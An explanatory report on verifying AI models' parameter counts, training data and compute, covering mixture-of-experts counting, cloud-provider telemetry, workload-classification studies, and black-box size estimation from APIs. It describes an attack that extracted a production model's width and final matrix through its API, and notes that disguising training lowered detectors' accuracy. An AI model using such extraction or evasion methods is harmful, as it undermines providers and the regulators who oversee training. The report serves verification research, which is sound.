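The new estimate is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Nesov reasons partly from the price Anthropic charges to use the model, which can fit either the old or the new estimate if other assumptions change. One of those assumptions is the precision of the arithmetic. Chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, so the same chip-hours can yield different totals. Nesov also points out that a statement about "most" Claude models could still be true if the strongest, the Mythos and Fable models,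 used more than 10^26 operations.

Improvements in algorithms seem to be a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, and Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches more small developers, who can least afford to comply. The same reasons apply to parameter counts, though a parameter threshold would probably need changing more often.

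### Which parameters to count

Suppose a rule covers models with at least 100 billion parameters. A developer builds a mixture-of-experts model with a shared core of 10 billion parameters and 128 experts of 1.5 billion parameters each. Each token uses the core and eight of the experts.

Total parameters: 10 + (128 × 1.5) = 202 billion

Active parameters: 10 + (8 × 1.5) = 22 billion

The developer trains the model on 20 trillion tokens.

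| | Using total parameters | Using active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 202 billion | 22 billion |
| At or above 100 billion? | Yes | No |
| Result of 6ND | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25 operations? | Yes | No |

For compute, only the right-hand column is correct, because experts that a token skips do no computation on it. A regulator who put the total into the formula would overstate the compute ninefold and wrongly place the model above the AI Act's threshold. A rule based on size must specify whether it means the total parameter count, which determines how much memory the model needs, or the active count, which determines how much arithmetic it does per token. Some designs use more experts for some tokens than for others, so a rule based on active parameters must also specify whether it means the average or the maximum. The simplest solution is to require both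 the total and active counts and set the threshold on one of them.

Other ambiguities come from what people do to a model after training. They often store its parameters at reduced precision to save memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The count is the same, but a checker who estimated it from the 4-bit file's size and assumed 16 bits would get 17.5 billion.

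An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that someone trains on top of an existing model without changing the original parameters. Someone who publishes a 200-million-parameter adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model could report 200 million, counting only what they made, or 70.2 billion, counting everything a user has to run. The smaller figure is below the one billion given in recital 98 of the AI Act.

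People also merge models, which can make the parameter count a poor guide to how much training went into the result. Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned copies of the 70-billion-parameter model leaves the count at 70 billion, even though the merged model reflects two rounds of fine-tuning. Stacking layers from both copies raises the count without any further training.

Many products combine several models, such as a small one for easy questions, a large one for hard ones and another that screens the answers. Heim and Koessler observe that there is no common distinction between a model and a system, and ask regulators to supply one. They treat the parameters and source code as the model, and calls to other models as part of the system. Under that definition, a developer would report each model separately and could stay under a parameter threshold by dividing the work among smaller models.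 Adding the parameter counts together would make ten unrelated small models behind one website look like one large model.

### Which data to count

The first choice in counting data is whether to count the text collected or the tokens processed, which differ by a factor of 164 for the Commission's model G. The scaling law assumes fresh text, and a model learns less from a passage each time the passage is repeated. The right figure for predicting model G's capability is therefore somewhere between the 61 billion tokens collected and the 10 trillion processed, though the right figure for calculating compute is 10 trillion.

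The size of a token also varies, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some cut more finely than others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected to Pachocki's proposal because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. The tokenizer also affects token counts. Ten trillion words come to 13 trillion tokens at 1.3 tokens per word and 18 trillion at 1.8. Processing the extra tokens takes computation, so the compute figure remains accurate, but D can't be used to compare how much text developers used. A rule about the amount of text would do better to count characters or bytes.

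Developers also discard much of the data they collect. If a developer gathers 100 trillion tokens of web pages and keeps 15 trillion after filtering, its training data is 15 trillion tokens in any ordinary sense. But it copied all 100 trillion, which may matter to a publisher whose pages were filtered out. Synthetic samples that a developer generates and discards aren't training data either, although the Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate them.

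When a developer builds a new version of a model by training an old one further, its training data can be counted in two ways. Nesov thinks it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue to pre-train existing models instead of always starting from scratch. If the first version of a model used 15 trillion tokens and the second began from it and used 5 trillion more, the developer could report D for the second as 5 trillion or 20 trillion. A rule about the model's data should require the 20 trillion figure, because the model has learned from all of those tokens, but records of the latest run would document only the last 5 trillion.

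Reinforcement learning makes the size of a data set hard to define. Suppose a developer has one million problems, each 200 tokens long, and its model tries every problem 64 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. The problems contain 200 million tokens and the attempts contain 640 billion, 3,200 times as many, and the developer could honestly report either count. For a 70-billion-parameter model, at the roughly 10N operations per token given earlier, this stage takes about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the pre-training compute in the running example.

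Parameter and token counts don't describe how the training program scored a model's attempts at tasks, which also shapes the model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心. These programs set tasks and score the results, and they have no natural size in tokens. An auditor who wanted to know what a model trained this way had learned to do would need to see the environments as well as the training text.

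Until a rule settles these points, third parties can find discrepancies between a declaration and the evidence but can't tell which ones come from false statements. A developer that declares 22 billion parameters for the 202-billion model, or 200 million tokens for the reinforcement learning stage, can say that it counted differently. Compute also needs counting rules, for instance on synthetic data and 8-bit arithmetic, but the upper limit calculated from a provider's chip-hours doesn't depend on the developer's definitions.

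### What size and data are still useful for

The strongest reason to keep a test of training data is that the data's content can indicate a particular danger that a general compute threshold would miss, as with biological sequences. A rule about content can also avoid most of the counting problems. If it applied to any model whose developer used material from a listed set of sources, a checker would not need to know the tokenizer, the number of passes or the listed material's share of the whole. The checker would still have to find out whether the material was used, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date, but it is easier to answer a yes-or-no question consistently than to decide what "primarily" means. However, such a rule would also cover a general-purpose model trained on a few listed files among trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Setting a minimum amount would prevent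 that but would require some counting again.

Parameter count is still useful for estimating who can run a model. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs its parameters in fast memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which requires at least eleven Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits it takes about 203 gigabytes and fits on three of them. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. People who download such a model can run it where no cloud company would notice or could cut them off.

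The relevant figure for this purpose is the total parameter count together with the precision, and a smaller number means less control. Rules such as recital 98 work the other way, setting a minimum size and leaving out the smallest models. This also matters more as density rises. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of 267 between January 2023 and December 2024, when their paper was published.

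## What a cloud provider's records show about a customer's model

A cloud provider's ordinary records put an upper limit on a customer's training compute but don't show the model's size or training data. The provider can probably also tell whether the customer was training a model or just running one. A 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what providers collect. Later experiments have made training easier to recognise, and some suggest that a provider could estimate a model's size by analysing network traffic or taking readings inside the chips. Learning about the training data would be harder.

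### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Lambda and CoreWeave, and talked to people in the industry. They sort the data a provider has or could have into five layers.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | What it can help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
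| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Amount of compute, kind of workload |
| Cluster (the linked machines) | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Amount of compute, kind of workload |
| Node (a single machine) | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Amount of compute, kind of workload |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | All of the above except identity, plus the model's architecture and training data |

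Customers can fake much of the identity data, but few rent enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim point out that orders this large usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

Billing data is the hardest record for a customer to falsify, because the provider generates it. It shows which chips the customer rented and for how long, and the order normally specifies how the machines are networked. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network is probably planning a large training run.

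Providers measure power and network traffic to keep their equipment working. Readings from inside a machine are harder to get, especially on "bare metal" services, where the customer controls all the software. The provider still controls the network, so it can at least see how much data the machines exchange.

Cloud providers choose not to collect customers' code and data. They promise not to look at a customer's files without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or comply with the law. According to Egan and Heim, this confidentiality hides the model's architecture, among other things. On most services, the only obstacle to inspection is a contract, which a legislature could override. But Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash against rules that seriously affect privacy. On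 the "confidential" services mentioned earlier, the obstacle is also technical.

### Three kinds of check

With these data, a provider could attempt three checks on a workload. Compute accounting estimates how many operations the workload used. Workload classification identifies the type of workload, such as training or deployment. Detailed workload verification checks specific facts about the code or data, such as the model's architecture or whether the developer trained on a certain data set. Heim and colleagues rate compute accounting as feasible and classification as likely feasible for large workloads. Only detailed verification requires the provider to see the customer's code or data.

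The provider can estimate how much compute a customer used from the chip-hours on the bill and an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieved). If it has measurements, such as instruction counts from counters in the chips, it can use those instead of the assumption. Power use also helps, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Some counters separate operations by numerical precision, which would show whether a customer used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, but recording that for an individual customer would be unusual today.

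Classifying a workload as training or serving relies on patterns of use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic leaves the cluster. When a company serves a finished model to users, activity usually rises and falls with demand, and requests and answers constantly pass in and out.

Neither compute accounting nor classification depends on what the customer's tokens represent. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, whether the token represents text or protein. If the developer of the ten-billion-parameter model described earlier had replaced its protein sequences with the same number of text tokens, the bill would have been the same, but Executive Order 14110 might have covered only the protein model.

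A cloud provider's records don't show a model's architecture, because large and small models both consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Detailed verification can reveal the architecture from the customer's code and the training data from the customer's files.

### What 4.4 million chip-hours leave open

Neither Heim and colleagues nor Egan and Heim extend the calculation to parameters and tokens, but the formula C = 6ND makes this easy. The following example uses a hypothetical customer.

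A provider's records show that the customer used 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to the 6.3 × 10^24 operations of the earlier example. If all of this went into training one dense language model, then

N × D = (6.3 × 10^24) / 6 = 1.05 × 10^24

Many different models fit that result.

| Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | 80 GB chips needed to hold one copy in training |
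|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 150 trillion | about 21,000 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 210 | 14 |
| 700 billion | 1.5 trillion | about 2 | 140 |

The provider would charge the same amount for all three models. A rule for models above 100 billion parameters would cover only the last, and a rule for models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens would cover only the first two.

The chips' memory might seem to narrow the range, because a model has to fit into it. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter. These hold the parameter itself, the latest calculated adjustment to it, a more precise copy and two running averages of past adjustments. The 6,000 chips have 480 terabytes between them:

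(480 × 10^12 bytes) / (16 bytes per parameter) = 30 × 10^12 parameters

Memory therefore rules out only models with more than 30 trillion parameters. The true limit is lower because training also stores intermediate results, but it would have to be less than a fortieth of that figure to exclude the 700-billion-parameter model. Even a single chip could hold five billion parameters, five times the minimum in recital 98 of the AI Act.

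Knowledge of how developers usually train models is more useful. A model with 30 trillion parameters would have been trained on only 35 billion tokens, about one for every 860 parameters, which no sensible developer would choose. If the checker assumes that the ratio lies between the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended in 2022 and the 60,000 of the European Commission's model C, the customer's model has between about 4 billion and 230 billion parameters, still a 55-fold range. This assumption could also exclude real models, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which was trained on about one token per parameter.

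For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation gives the number of active parameters. The total could be many times larger, and the amount of memory is the only thing in the provider's records that limits it.

The compute figure is uncertain. At the 20% to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues give, the same chip-hours correspond to between 3.1 × 10^24 and 9.4 × 10^24 operations. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and roughly twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Only the full-speed figure is a strict upper limit, but a regulator that acted on it would investigate this customer, whose real compute was well below the threshold.

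Some of the chip-hours may also have gone into other work, such as training several small models or serving a finished one. Egan and Heim say that total compute use could be two to four times that of the training run, because developers refine a model repeatedly. On that basis, the run in the example took between 1.6 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^24 operations, and a 70-billion-parameter model would have processed about 4 to 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A developer may also divide a run among several providers, in which case no single provider's records cover all of it.

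Chip-hours are more informative when the parameter count is known from another source. The chip-hours in the example are enough to train a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters on at most about 37 trillion tokens, even at full 16-bit speed. A developer that declared 50 trillion would need to explain the difference, for example by showing that it used 8-bit arithmetic or a second provider.

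Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest using these records to find out whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. The records could also put an upper limit on how much text a customer brought in. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. If only 6 terabytes had entered the cluster, the customer could hardly have imported 15 trillion tokens of distinct text, even compressed. It could still have processed that many tokens by repeating a smaller data set or by generating text on the rented chips. The developer of the Commission's model G, for example, went through its training text 164 times, and that text would take up only about a quarter of a terabyte. A large transfer is even weaker evidence of how much text a model was trained on, since it might consist of video, or of text that the developer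 later threw away.

### How reliably providers can recognise training

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. According to the interviews, providers often already collect cluster and node measurements and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Much of the raw data therefore exists, but the interviews don't show that any provider has used it to check compliance with a rule.

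Their paper's experimental evidence comes mainly from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains node measurements for more than 3,000 workloads. Classifiers trained on these data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Recognizing a familiar architecture is much easier than measuring the size of an unfamiliar model, so this result does not conflict with their view that providers can't verify architecture.

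Heim and colleagues doubt that the accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers produced most of the labelled examples themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and covered only a few hardware configurations and scales. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The patterns will change as developers adopt new methods and chips, so a provider would have to keep updating its classifier.

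In April 2026, Ansari rated classification ready for use where customers cooperate, but noted that no published study had measured how often detection from power use alone raises false alarms. Two studies have since reported error rates for classifiers that use power or other physical readings.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference (running a finished model), scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the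 training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

These results address part of the objection about hardware, although the classifier did worse when it was transferred between consumer and data-centre chips. The objection about realistic workloads remains, because Rahman and Tajdari also ran the workloads themselves, on at most eight chips at a time. False alarms could still be a problem. If a provider applied the classifier to 1,000 jobs, including 20 training jobs, it would probably catch all 20 but would also flag about 30 others. The provider could reduce this number by looking only at very large jobs and by asking flagged customers what they were doing.

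The readings in that study pass through software on the machine, so they are trustworthy only if whoever controls the machine can't alter them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models (4 billion to 21 billion parameters) and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use at the end of each step, when the program updates the parameters and memory speed limits the chip. The experiment used only one chip, and an auditor would need physical access to install such a probe. Accuracy fell in both studies when the researchers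 disguised training as something else, though they recovered much of the loss by improving their classifiers.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers a harder case, in which the checker can trust neither the machine nor the chip. Timing and memory tests can still indicate whether the chip is in use. This helps with compute accounting but reveals less about the workload than classification does.

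None of these methods produces a parameter count. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier works on unfamiliar models because it relies on features that training runs share, whatever the model's size. Gargiulo and Kulp also chose features that don't depend on the signal's overall strength. Their recordings may contain information about size, but the classifier was not designed to extract it.

### Measurements that come closer to model size

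Network traffic may be the best source of information about a customer's model that providers already have. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built to find faults on a commercial training platform. The platform's engineers know which machines each customer rents, but not how many training jobs the customer runs on them or how those jobs are set up. But the network switches log the source, destination, size and timing of each transfer between machines.

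The system identified 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 chips from one minute of these logs, and the internal customers running the jobs confirmed the result. It groups chips by which ones exchange data, because chips do so only with others working on the same job. It then determines how each job divides its work. In data parallelism, the developer runs several copies of the model on different data, and the copies exchange their calculated adjustments at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes results to the next group. The system can distinguish the two because pipeline transfers between two chips are all the same size, while the exchanges at the end of a step vary in size. It classified every communicating pair of chips correctly in five jobs with 1,024 chips each.

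Jiang and colleagues' results suggest two ways to estimate a model's size, though they don't do so themselves. One is to work out how much memory each copy of the model has, which gives a tighter limit on its parameter count. If a job runs 16 copies of a model on 1,024 chips, each copy occupies 64 chips. With 80 gigabytes per chip and 16 bytes per parameter, a copy can have at most 320 billion parameters, compared with about 5 trillion if the provider knows only the total number of chips. The limit is higher if the copies divide some of the stored values among themselves, as they often do.

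The other way uses the amount of data that the copies exchange. At 16 bits per value, the adjustments take up 140 gigabytes per step for a 70-billion-parameter model and 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. A provider that could isolate this traffic might estimate N, then divide the compute by 6N to get an upper limit on D. It would have to allow for exchanges inside a machine, which the switches don't log, and for software that compresses the data or splits it up differently. For a mixture-of-experts model, the traffic would depend on the total number of parameters and the compute on the active number, so the division would give the wrong D. Nobody has shown how accurate such an estimate would be, but even a rough one would let the provider tell apart the 7-billion and 700-billion-parameter models in the example, which it can't do from the bill.

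*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests claims about a model's size directly during inference. It uses readings from inside the chip, since a model's width and number of layers determine how many operations its matrix multiplications take and how much data they load. Given a claimed minimum or maximum size, a program looks for a model that would violate the claim but still fit the readings. The published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) tests minimum sizes on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen and on three types of Nvidia chip. It sets the claimed minimum at either 0.75 times the true size, which makes the claim true, or 1.25 times, which makes it false, and checks whether the program can tell the two apart.

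This is much closer to verifying a parameter count than anything in a provider's billing records. But the tests involve models generating text and don't show that the method works during training. Rahman and Tajdari also put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. That rules out continuous monitoring but not a short spot check, and the minimum-size test generates only two tokens. The provider would need access to the chip's counters, which is hard to get on bare-metal services. It would also have to show that the model it measured was the one the customer trained.

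Attackers have learned more from physical signals. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the architecture and even the parameters of neural networks from signals such as magnetic fields. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routed it, since the choice of experts depends on the token. Hardware activity can therefore, in principle, reveal something about architecture or data. However, reconstructing what a user typed is a much smaller task than auditing trillions of training tokens on thousands of chips, and a provider that used such methods would break the confidentiality it sells.

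In an appendix, Heim and colleagues propose recognising training by watching for changes to a model's parameters in memory. Training rewrites the parameters at every step, but inference leaves them unchanged. Providers can't yet observe these changes, but doing so could also help to estimate N, because the amount of memory rewritten would grow with the number of parameters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, considers devices that would copy the data passing between chips, not just log its volume. An analyst could compare this data with what the developer declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that checking most rules on models, data and code requires finding out which of these a developer actually used. They think network devices and power sensors could eventually help with this, but expect that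 determined states could get around them until much more research is done.

### When the provider is also the developer

A provider's records are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are partners or the same company. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both sides profit from rapid progress in AI. Their examples are Google, which builds data centres for its own AI products, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had close financial ties with Microsoft and Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships of this kind in January 2024.

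An independent cloud company has little reason to lie for a customer, but it can't see the code or the data. A company that trains models in its own data centre has all five layers, including the exact parameter count and every training file, but anything it tells a regulator is only a declaration. There may be no bill either, since the company isn't selling chip-hours. Ansari notes that cloud billing records don't cover computing on a developer's own premises.

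Electricity use can provide some outside evidence, because the electricity company would have its own record of the site's consumption. Ansari points out that data centres already meter their power and that a regulator could convert consumption into a rough compute figure. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 4.4 million chip-hours would take about 3 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. But the regulator couldn't tell from power use alone whether the chips were used for AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Even if it knew that all the electricity went into training, it would have only another estimate of C.

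For developers with their own data centres, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections by the regulator, and rules like those for companies that run their own banks. They also suggest making a provider's operating licence, or its access to the most advanced chips, conditional on following the rules. Where the provider is a separate company with close ties to the developer, they would require it to be independent enough for its reports to be credible, and consider using competition law to limit the partnerships most likely to lead to collusion.

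## Estimating a model's size from outside

Anyone can count the parameters of a published model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders see only its answers, price and response speed. Researchers have tried to estimate the parameter count from each of these. Their estimates are precise enough to distinguish a model with 20 billion parameters from one with a trillion, but usually too rough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold near its size.

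### Published models

A downloaded model consists mostly of matrices (tables of numbers), and its files list the dimensions of each one. To get the parameter count, a checker multiplies each matrix's dimensions and adds up the results. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of about 3.188 billion parameters each, and another 4.2 billion in the two matrices that convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and back:

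(126 × 3.188 billion) + 4.2 billion ≈ 405.9 billion

Anyone with the model files can check Meta's parameter count. For a mixture-of-experts model, the files also give the number of experts and how many of them process each token, which is enough to calculate the number of active parameters. A regulator that obtained a closed model's files, for example under Article 92 of the AI Act, could do the same count in minutes.

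### Width

In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed that a commercial model's interface could reveal one of the model's dimensions, its width. The width, h, is the length of the list of internal numbers that a language model uses in its last step. The model multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. Because all the scores come from h numbers, they can vary in only h independent ways. A researcher who keeps collecting sets of scores will find that, after the first h sets, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens is the width.

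The interfaces of the time returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the score of any token. Researchers could reconstruct full sets of scores by doing this repeatedly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and recovered the whole final matrix of each for under $20. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) estimated that width at about 4,096.

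Width limits the plausible sizes of a dense model but doesn't determine its size. A layer of standard design has about 12h² parameters, so a dense model with L layers has roughly

N = 12 × L × h²

At a width of 4,096, each layer has about 0.2 billion parameters. Models of that width usually have around 32 layers, which gives 6.4 billion parameters, or about 7 billion with the token matrices. Finlayson and colleagues therefore thought that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion parameters, unless it was a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts can have many more parameters at the same width and number of layers. The French company Mistral has published two models with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. Mistral 7B is dense and has 7 billion parameters, while Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture of experts and has 47 billion.

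OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, and the changes made it much harder to carry out. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less access but is less accurate. It estimates a model's width through a restricted interface, then combines the width with the time the model takes to produce its first token to estimate depth and parameter count. On 32 open models, the average error for width was 23%. For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were within 53% of the true values. With an error of that size, a 70-billion-parameter model could be estimated at anywhere from 33 billion to 107 billion parameters.

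### Price and speed

Before these attacks, people mostly estimated a closed model's size from its price and how fast it generated text, and many still do. To produce a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, so memory speed limits how many active parameters a model can have at a given output speed. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so eight read about 26.8 trillion. If a service running on eight H100s generates 100 tokens per second for a user, it can read at most 268 billion bytes per token. That is enough for 134 billion active parameters stored at 16 bits, 268 billion at 8 bits or 536 billion at 4 bits.

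An outsider normally doesn't know the precision, the type of chip or how many chips share the work. Even the upper limit is not strict, because many services have a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. Using prices adds further unknowns, such as the provider's profit margin and how many users' requests it processes together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, puts the uncertainty of these methods at a factor of two or more. Vladimir Nesov's old and new guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 series differ by less than that. These errors carry over into outside estimates of training compute.

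Price and speed also depend mainly on the active parameters and say little about the total.

### What a model knows

Li's own method estimates the total parameter count from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a small town was founded the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about nine bits. Earlier experiments found that language models hold roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits per parameter, storing a billion such dates would take at least 4.5 billion parameters.

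Nobody can ask a model a billion questions, so Li uses a sample of 1,400. At nine bits each, the answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters, so storage requirements alone are almost no help in estimating the size of a model that gets them all right. The estimate depends instead on the statistical pattern that larger models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts.

The questions come in seven tiers of 200, which range in difficulty from naming the capital of Norway to naming the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). A language model wrote about 400 of them, and these are mostly in the easy tiers because it couldn't reliably produce questions beyond its own knowledge. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database, or ask about the work of particular computer scientists. Li sorted the questions by giving them to six models of increasing size. A question belongs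 to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li averaged each model's scores over the seven tiers.

To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives

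log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67

or about 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of five points in the score doubles the estimate.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so its top is about ten times its bottom. Li had excluded some open models from the calibration because they refused far too many questions or had lost knowledge in later training. A regulator couldn't tell from outside whether a closed model had either problem, so the real error for closed models may be larger.

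For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters (an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). The method could therefore complement estimates based on price and speed.

### Refusals and scoring rules

Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, with extended reasoning switched off, rise once and then fall steeply.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
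| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Anthropic's later models more often decline to answer when they are unsure, and a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Li thinks this explains their lower size estimates, rather than Anthropic having made the models smaller. Li can't test directly whether a model knows a fact it won't state, and so treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

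Claude Opus 4.1 is clearer evidence that something other than size affects the scores. It scored 70.7% with extended reasoning and 56.1% without it. By Li's formula, those scores correspond to about 850 billion and 100 billion parameters, but the model has the same parameters in both settings.

Scoring wrong answers below refusals would favour cautious models but add another arbitrary choice. With no penalty, Li estimates GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. Deducting two points for each wrong answer lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, to 1.3 trillion and raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 to 1.5 trillion. Both scoring rules fit the open models about equally well, so calibrating against them doesn't show which closed model is larger.

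Li's first version, from April 2026, penalised wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the result and found that it depended heavily on an undisclosed step in which Li's program raised any negative score for a tier to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. The fitted line of score against size became flatter, so a high score corresponded to a larger model. After removing this step and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

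They thought the basic idea was sound but regarded their own figure as a sign of how unreliable the estimates were. Li agreed in a reply that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present. The revised version, which has no penalty, gives 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The model now has three estimates from much the same questions, and the largest is more than six times the smallest.

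### Memorised books

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tries to establish only a minimum size for a model. The method uses 37 texts that nearly every developer's training data should include many times, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nikolić gives a model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from one of these texts and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of the texts and are right more often. Asking for a single word from a famous book also avoids most refusals.

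Each model gets about 123,000 prompts, including some from four obscure texts that serve as a baseline. Nikolić condenses the results into one number and uses 19 dense open models, with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, to convert it into a size. When he predicted each of these models' sizes from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two, so he halves the estimate to get a lower bound. He also compares the model with each dense model of known size. If it does significantly better across the texts than one of them, he takes the larger of that model's size and the halved estimate as the final bound.

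Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, shouldn't do better than a dense model with the same total. He reports that his lower bounds on total size held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested, but one of these results appears to be wrong. He lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion, and gives it a lower bound of 151 billion. But the experts in this design share some layers, and Mixtral 8x22B, the model it was built from, has 141 billion parameters. The bound is therefore about 7% too high. To avoid this mistake, a checker should count the parameters in a model's files and not rely on its name.

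For the other 15 models, the bounds were between 11% and 60% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound was 111 billion. Because the ratio varies so much, multiplying a bound by a fixed number won't reliably give the true size.

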